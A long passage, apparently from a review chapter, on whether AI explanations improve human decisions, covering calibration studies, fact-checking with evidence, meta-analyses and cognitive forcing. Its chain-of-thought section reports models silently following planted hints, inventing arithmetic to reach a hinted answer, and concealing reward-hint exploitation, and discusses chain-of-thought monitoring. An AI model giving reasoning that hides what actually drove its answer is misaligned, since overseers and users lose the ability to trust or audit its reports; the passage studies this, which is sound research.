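Each model's internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the models' own confidence matched their real accuracy more closely than participants' estimates did. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

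The choice of questions may have widened the calibration gap. The researchers selected questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have been overconfident here even if they judged explanations well. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because people who overestimated every answer could still have rated the right answers higher than the wrong ones.

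In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses. A vendor could therefore increase users' trust in a product by making its explanations longer.

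People were least confident when a model wrote that it was not sure and most confident when it wrote that it was sure. To simulate a better system, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, for example "not sure" when its confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed. This suggests an easy improvement, but nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Steyvers thinks such changes could help users distinguish fact from fiction, according to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

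Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate, much as confidence scores had not improved the income predictions. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They knew too little about the subjects to correct the model, even when its wording gave them good reason to doubt it.

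### Evidence beside the explanation

Someone who doesn't know the answer may still be able to check a document. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to evaluate an AI fact-checker. Each participant saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

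The explanations differed between groups. One claim, for example, was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. The verdict explanation quoted a document stating that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and described how each affected the model's certainty. The third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

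| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts. In all three groups, participants were 37 to 39 percentage points more likely to use a right verdict than a wrong one. They reported basing 68% of their decisions at least partly on the documents, more than on any other source of information. Several participants wrote that comparing an explanation with the documents helped them notice mistakes in the AI's logic.

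The experiment can't show that evidence works better than explanations, because every group had access to the documents. Warren and colleagues would have needed a group without the documents to measure what they added. Participants also used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so the documents did not prevent overreliance. *Use* is a limited measure of a good decision here, because a person who chose to do more research on a correct claim lost some time but made no mistake.

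Participants who saw an explanation opened fewer documents and were not noticeably more likely to use a wrong verdict, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. These explanations quoted the documents, so readers could quickly compare the two, as the quiz players did when an AI cited a clue from the question. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations for consistency, which a live system would not do.

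People seem more likely to check source documents when they are on the same screen. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for some health questions. In the fact-checking experiment, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the participants in this experiment knew their job was to evaluate the AI.

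The researchers left out the names of the sources so that familiar names would not sway participants, but many participants wanted to know them. Some tried to guess a document's reliability from its style, and some trusted it more because it contained statistics. A language model can generate statistics as easily as any other text, so users need to know where they came from. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

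*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints this experiment and describes how the uncertainty explanations work. A program finds the pairs of phrases in the claim and the documents that most affect the model's certainty, and the language model writes an explanation based on them. The researchers test faithfulness by inserting a word into the input. If the word shifts the model's certainty, a faithful explanation should mention it.

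The thesis compares two ways of making the model use the phrases, which are adjusting its internal attention to them and giving it written examples to follow. Adjusting attention produced more faithful explanations, but human judges found the explanations based on examples more helpful. A developer who chose a method by asking users would therefore pick the one that gives less faithful explanations.

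### Adding a hint to test a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, so it may not be a faithful record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to the prompt.

They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint, and calculate

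faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Suppose the hint makes a model switch to C on 30 of 100 questions, and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, a rate of 40%. In the other 18 cases, a reader would see an argument for C with no sign that the hint led the model to choose it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They planted hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and models followed them without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they changed its answer, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), however, summarises the same work as finding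 rates below 20%. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. Young tested no closed commercial models, so these results may not apply to them.

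The results depended heavily on how Young judged whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the main method, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The alternative method counted any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

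| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

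If a chain of thought mentioned the professor and then presented an independent argument for his answer, it could pass under the alternative method and fail under the main one. The models also ranked differently under the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came seventh under the main method and first under the alternative.

Such differences make it hard to tell whether models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even in Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

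People who read only a model's final answer learn much less about its reasons. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An organisation that wants to check such a model's reasons therefore has to keep the chain of thought as well as the answer.

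### What the hint test misses

Researchers who use hints can test only for influences they have planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions in models' answers without using hints. A model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model may have written both to support a yes.

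Readers can detect some unfaithful reasoning by checking the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a series of steps that ended in 4 but included invented arithmetic. An analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Someone who checked the arithmetic could have caught this without access to the model. Models can also make a mistake in the written steps, correct it internally without writing the correction down, and still reach the right answer.

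There are reasons not to dismiss chains of thought altogether. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, but it may need to write down intermediate results to finish a long calculation. Researchers can test this by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting an error into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, the reason may be only that the model ran out of room to write.

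The same thesis reports that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness often did not improve its scores on others. The measures probably capture different things, so a vendor that advertises a "faithful" model should state which test it used.

A chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring, because an auditor can investigate any forbidden reason it mentions, though she learns little if it mentions none. Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend decisions, and some files contain a colleague's note suggesting refusal, which changes the recommendation in 100 of them. If the model acknowledged such notes as often as Young's models acknowledged the professor, reading the chains of thought would reveal about 54 of these files. Running every file again without the note would reveal nearly all of them and wouldn't require the auditor to trust anything the model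 writes, but somebody would have to suspect the note first.

### What would make the text a justification

A correct mathematical proof establishes its conclusion even if a language model guessed the conclusion and wrote the proof afterwards. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still justify a decision if its reasons are good enough and other people can check them.

Suppose a language model writes to Ana that the lender refused her loan because of a missed payment in March. To contest this, she needs access to the payment record and the lender's policy. Warren and colleagues note that language models often invent references, so somebody has to check that both documents are real and that they support the letter's claims. For example, the policy might exist but allow one missed payment, in which case it would contradict the reason Ana was given.

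The claims have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Ana can use a bank statement to disprove a claim that she missed a payment on a certain date, but she can't disprove that her "overall profile raises concerns". A longer letter would help her only if it contained more claims she could test, and Steyvers's results suggest that the extra length could make her more likely to accept a mistaken refusal.

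Any statement of uncertainty should come from a measurement. A language model can write "I am somewhat sure" about anything. The phrase becomes informative if the system uses it only when its confidence falls within a certain range, and if a lender using the model has counted how often such answers are right. A loan officer could then read "somewhat sure" as, for example, right about seven times in ten.

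True claims with real sources can still mislead by leaving things out. Warren and colleagues warn that a model could select only the evidence that supports its verdict, which would be harder to notice in long documents. One remedy they discuss is to show the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, much as GridOptions shows operators the advantages and disadvantages of several plans.

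That remedy would not expose every bad reason. Suppose Ana and another applicant have identical finances, including one missed payment each. The model rejects Ana, citing her missed payment and linking to the record, but approves the other applicant. Every statement in Ana's letter is true, and the policy may well permit the refusal, but the missed payment can't explain why the model treated the two applicants differently. If the lender suspects that their names made the difference, it can swap them and run both files again.

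## Pooled experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Several research groups have now published meta-analyses on explanations or on people working with AI, combining many experiments to estimate an average effect. Their results can seem contradictory, mainly because they compare people who see explanations against different baselines.

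### Three comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a certain level. People working without AI were right 46.5% of the time. Those who saw an AI's answer were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 74% of the time. Of the total gain of 27.5 percentage points over working without AI, the answer alone accounted for 21.5 and the explanation added only 6.

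People using an AI can also be compared with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. The AI helped, but people would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%, better than either alone.

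An organisation might need any of these comparisons. A hospital with no AI can use the comparison with no AI to decide whether to buy an explained system. If it already has an AI that gives answers, it needs to know what explanations would add, and only the comparison with unexplained answers can tell it. The comparison with the better partner shows whether the person and the AI should share the decision at all. (Some papers call the comparison with unexplained answers "AI only", although a person still makes the decision.)

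The experiments measure performance on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common one, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with explanations − average without) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much participants' scores vary, and J is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. In the meal experiment, the explanation added 6 points and s was about 11.8, so g was 0.50. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly typical of these experiments, a g of 0.1 means one extra right answer in 100.

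### What the researchers pooled

Schemmer and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2022 and found 393 articles, nine of which met their criteria. Studies had to use a classification task, measure accuracy, and assign different participants to each experimental condition, because people may do better the second time they do a task.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies from 27 articles, selected from a larger literature under similar rules. To be included, a study had to show participants a feature attribution, a counterfactual or an example while they were making the decision. Haag excluded studies that asked people to predict the model's output instead of the right answer.

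Vaccaro and colleagues included any experiment from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers. Only some of the experiments included explanations. The table shows each average effect with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| | Compared with no AI | Compared with unexplained answers | Compared with the better partner |
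|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | Not tested |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Not tested |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, with explanations | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | Not tested | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, without explanations | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | Not tested | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

In pooled experiments, people make clearly better decisions with an AI that gives explanations than with no AI, but they do about as well with an AI that gives none. With or without explanations, a person and an AI together do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone.

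The gain over deciding without AI also depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues found an average gain of 0.72 for text tasks, such as judging reviews, and 0.01 for tasks that use tables of facts, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Lenders and courts mostly use tables, so the second figure is discouraging, but it comes from only two articles.

### About one more right answer in 100

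Haag's estimate of 0.09 for the effect of explanations themselves corresponds to about one extra right answer in 100. A single experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it isn't surprising that most experiments find no effect.

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's answer. But the interval around their estimate easily includes Haag's, so the two meta-analyses' results agree more than their conclusions do. The meta-analyses also separated explained from unexplained AI differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas some people in Haag's unexplained-AI comparison groups saw confidence scores.

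An average can hide large differences between experiments, so Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range where they would expect the true effect in a new study to fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a new explanation in a new setting might lower accuracy by about six points or raise it by about seven. The largest gain in their comparison of AI answers with and without explanations, 1.36 standard deviations, came from a study with only about 15 people in each group.

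Haag also checked whether weaker studies reported larger benefits. With an assistant, he rated each study using a standard tool from medical research, which asks questions such as whether the researchers assigned participants at random and whether they reported all their results. Compared with unexplained answers, the average effects were:

| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
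| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer clearly different from zero. This is a good reason to treat 0.09 as an upper estimate, but Haag rated only four of the 33 studies as high risk, so the pattern rests on little evidence. He also departed from the tool by rating studies as low risk if their only fault was having no published plan. In the comparison with no AI, gains were larger in the low-risk studies than in the others, though this could be due to chance.

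The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for feature attributions, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for examples and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that type alone does not determine how well people perform, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are too wide to show that all three types work equally well. The result for counterfactuals is also weak evidence of how useful they are in a refusal letter, because participants were deciding whether an AI's answer was right, not how to contest a decision or get a better one.

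### When the AI is better than the person

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result of combining people and AI depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, as the participants judging birds apparently could, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

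Explanations should help most in the second situation, by showing people which of the AI's answers to leave unchanged. But the averages were nearly equal with and without explanations, which suggests that explanations usually don't do this. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and the experiments with explanations may also have had harder tasks or better models.

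Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53, from 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most papers did not report how the AI did alone.

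In this review, AI that gave an explanation was associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict Haag, because a comparison with people who had no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. The researchers also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

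Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone can be too strict a test for high-stakes decisions. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, an organisation may have to keep a person in charge for legal, ethical or safety reasons. It may also prefer slightly lower average accuracy if the person prevents rare disasters. Suppose a grid operator wrongly rejects ten harmless recommendations but stops one that would have caused a blackout. She is less accurate than the AI, but the company would still want her to review its recommendations.

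People can also use information from an AI for more than deciding whether to accept its answer. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, and the AI used that feedback in its assessment. The resulting assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance like this, and in one of them people did better alone, so the method is promising but hardly tested.

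### Persuasion

One reason for the small average effect is that explanations make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them judge it. This is what Bansal and colleagues found when people's acceptance of the AI's advice rose whether it was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues give the accuracy figures for two of the tasks:

| | Law-school admission questions | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
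| No AI | 58% | 82% |
| AI's answer with a confidence score | 69.5% | 89% |
| AI's answer with an explanation | 68% to 70% | 87.5% to 89.5% |

As in the experiments with language-model explanations, blind agreement alone could produce a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 18 of the 30. If explanations persuade her to accept the AI's answer on three more of the 30, chosen at random, she gains 1.8 right answers on average and loses 1.2. Her accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, which is a g of 0.06 if the standard deviation is 10 points. Haag's estimate of 0.09 could therefore come almost entirely from persuasion. If the AI were right on only 12 of the 30, the same persuasion would lower her accuracy by 0.6 points.

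If this account is right, explanations will help where the AI is much better than the person and do harm where the AI is worse. Haag could not test this because most of the studies did not report the measures needed, including the AI's accuracy.

Persuasion may also cancel out a real benefit of explanations. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each of the AI's answers. They counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement to follow the AI's wrong advice. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But it also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more mistakes of this kind. Explanations did not have comparable effects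 on how often people accepted correct advice.

The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they could only measure trust and feelings of responsibility, so the split between helpful and harmful effects depends on their statistical model. Still, an average near zero could come from people ignoring explanations or from helpful and harmful effects cancelling out. If people ignore explanations, designers should make them more noticeable, but that could make matters worse if the explanations already persuade people too much.

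### Making people think first

People may accept explained answers because they don't think about them. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs intended to make people think, called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw the answer and explanation immediately. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

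Cognitive forcing makes people put in more effort, but the effort helps only if they know something relevant or the explanation gives them something to check. In the income experiment, everyone made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and the bar chart still didn't help. The quiz teams also answered first, but they could compare the AI's evidence with the question, and they often corrected themselves.

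The pooled data can't yet show how well cognitive forcing works in general. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded when participants saw the AI's advice in the experiments from the 2024 review. Of 370 results, 114 came from people who decided before seeing the advice, eight from people who had to wait for it and eight from people who had to ask for it. In 236, people saw the advice while deciding. None of the meta-analyses discussed here reports whether the effect of explanations depended on when people saw the advice.

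### The cost of checking

Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be a sensible use of time. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and they tested this with mazes. The AI suggested an exit, and its explanation was a line showing the path. Checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze, and explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were hard. They made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway.

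The reasoning works like this. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs a person 50 cents, so accepting its answers unchecked costs her 10 cents on average. Suppose also that she always gets the right answer if she does the task herself or checks the explanation, but that both take effort, which she values in cents:

| Effort of doing the task | Effort of checking the explanation | Average cost of accepting unchecked | Cheapest choice |
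|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No explanation | 10 | Accept unchecked |
| 15 | 4 | 10 | Check the explanation |
| 15 | 12 | 10 | Accept unchecked |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | Do the task |

The explanation prevents mistakes only in the second row. In the third, it takes too long to read, and in the last, she doesn't need it.

Higher stakes should make people check more. If a mistake costs $50 instead of 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, accepting its answers unchecked costs $10 each on average, so a person should check even a long explanation. Experiments that pay participants a few cents per answer may therefore underestimate how carefully a doctor would read an explanation. But a doctor with a full waiting room also has less time for each check.

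### Whether the explanation can settle the question

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only if they help a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer. For example, an attribution showing which factors led a model to predict that a borrower will default takes a few seconds to read, but nobody can confirm the prediction from it. By contrast, a person can quickly confirm that a proposed path through a maze is correct by following it.

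This account fits the pooled results well. It would predict a small average effect, because most of the explanations in Haag's studies were post-hoc explanations of a model, and in many tasks in this literature, such as predicting reoffending or income, people cannot verify the answer on the spot. It could also explain why the type of explanation made no clear difference, because an example might settle one question and be irrelevant to another. Haag gives a similar explanation, that the form of the information has to suit the task.

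Explanations that only persuade people would also have a small average effect on accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether explanations persuade people or help them verify answers. Researchers need to measure separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and its wrong ones. People will accept more of both if explanations only persuade, but if explanations let them verify answers, they will reject more wrong ones without rejecting more right ones.

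Individual experiments have produced both patterns. Marusich and colleagues, like Bansal and colleagues, found that acceptance of wrong answers rose along with acceptance of right ones. In the meal experiment, however, explanations that used examples helped people identify the AI's errors. A person can compare a photograph of one meal with photographs of similar meals, so this is roughly what Fok and Weld would expect. (Participants nevertheless preferred and trusted explanations that gave rules.)

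The accounts are therefore compatible. People look for errors if checking is easy enough or the system makes them think, and they find errors if the explanation gives them a way to verify the answer. Otherwise the explanation mostly serves as an argument for accepting the answer. Verifiability seems the most important of the three conditions, because neither extra effort nor a shorter explanation can make up for having no way to verify the answer.

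### Learning from outcomes

People might also learn how useful an explanation is by finding out afterwards whether the AI was right. Suppose a radiologist sees that an AI's pneumonia diagnoses are usually wrong when its heat map highlights a drainage tube. She couldn't have known this from the first heat map she saw, but after enough cases she can treat a highlighted tube as a warning.

Berger and colleagues looked for signs of such learning by reanalysing the studies in the 2024 review. Participants were told the right answer during the main task in only 10 of the 74 studies. The table compares the person and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. It includes 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model.

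| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

In experiments with explanations, feedback was associated with a result 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94), and the researchers estimated a 97% probability that the difference was positive. They found no evidence that feedback mattered in experiments without explanations.

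Berger and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback is stronger than their data support. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it isn't clear that a human and an AI working together with both do better than the better of the two alone. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from other differences between the experiments.

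The choice of tasks may well explain this result. Three of the seven tasks with both explanations and feedback come from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. On such tasks, it is easier for people and the AI together to outperform either alone. In that study, the combination did just as well when people saw only a confidence score, so the explanations can't have been responsible.

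Other experiments suggest that explanations and feedback together are not enough to improve accuracy. Participants in the income experiment and those who read language-model explanations in the study by Marusich and colleagues learned the right answer after each case, but explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in either experiment. Perhaps 20 or 40 cases are too few to learn what a misleading explanation looks like. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a participant who sees 30 cases encounters only six errors.

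The idea is still plausible and important to test, because many people who make high-stakes decisions rarely get feedback. An emergency doctor, for example, may not hear what happened to a patient who moved to another ward. If explanations depend on feedback, a hospital that sent its doctors the final diagnoses might gain more than one that bought better explanations.

### How far the results carry over

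All 370 results that Berger and colleagues coded came from laboratory or online experiments in which people did one task at a time. In 332 of them, participants did a single session. The median number of cases was 30. A control-room operator may use the same tool for years, which gives her more chance to learn its weaknesses. But she may also be answering the telephone and watching several screens, so she has less time to look for those weaknesses on any given day.

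Many participants had no professional experience of the decisions they made. In the 2024 review, 164 of the 370 results came from crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Participants' mistakes also had no real consequences, even in serious tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much explanations could help experts. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other participants did, but this doesn't show that experts gain more from explanations.

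The meta-analyses also depend on what the original researchers measured. Haag pooled only accuracy, leaving out time, effort and long-term learning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends also measuring how well people recover from an AI's errors. Accuracy can also hide a change in the kinds of errors people make. In an experiment on toxic online comments that Schemmer and colleagues describe, explanations left accuracy almost unchanged at around 52%, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. If a heat map had the same effect on doctors looking for heart failure, they would send more sick patients home while their accuracy stayed the same.
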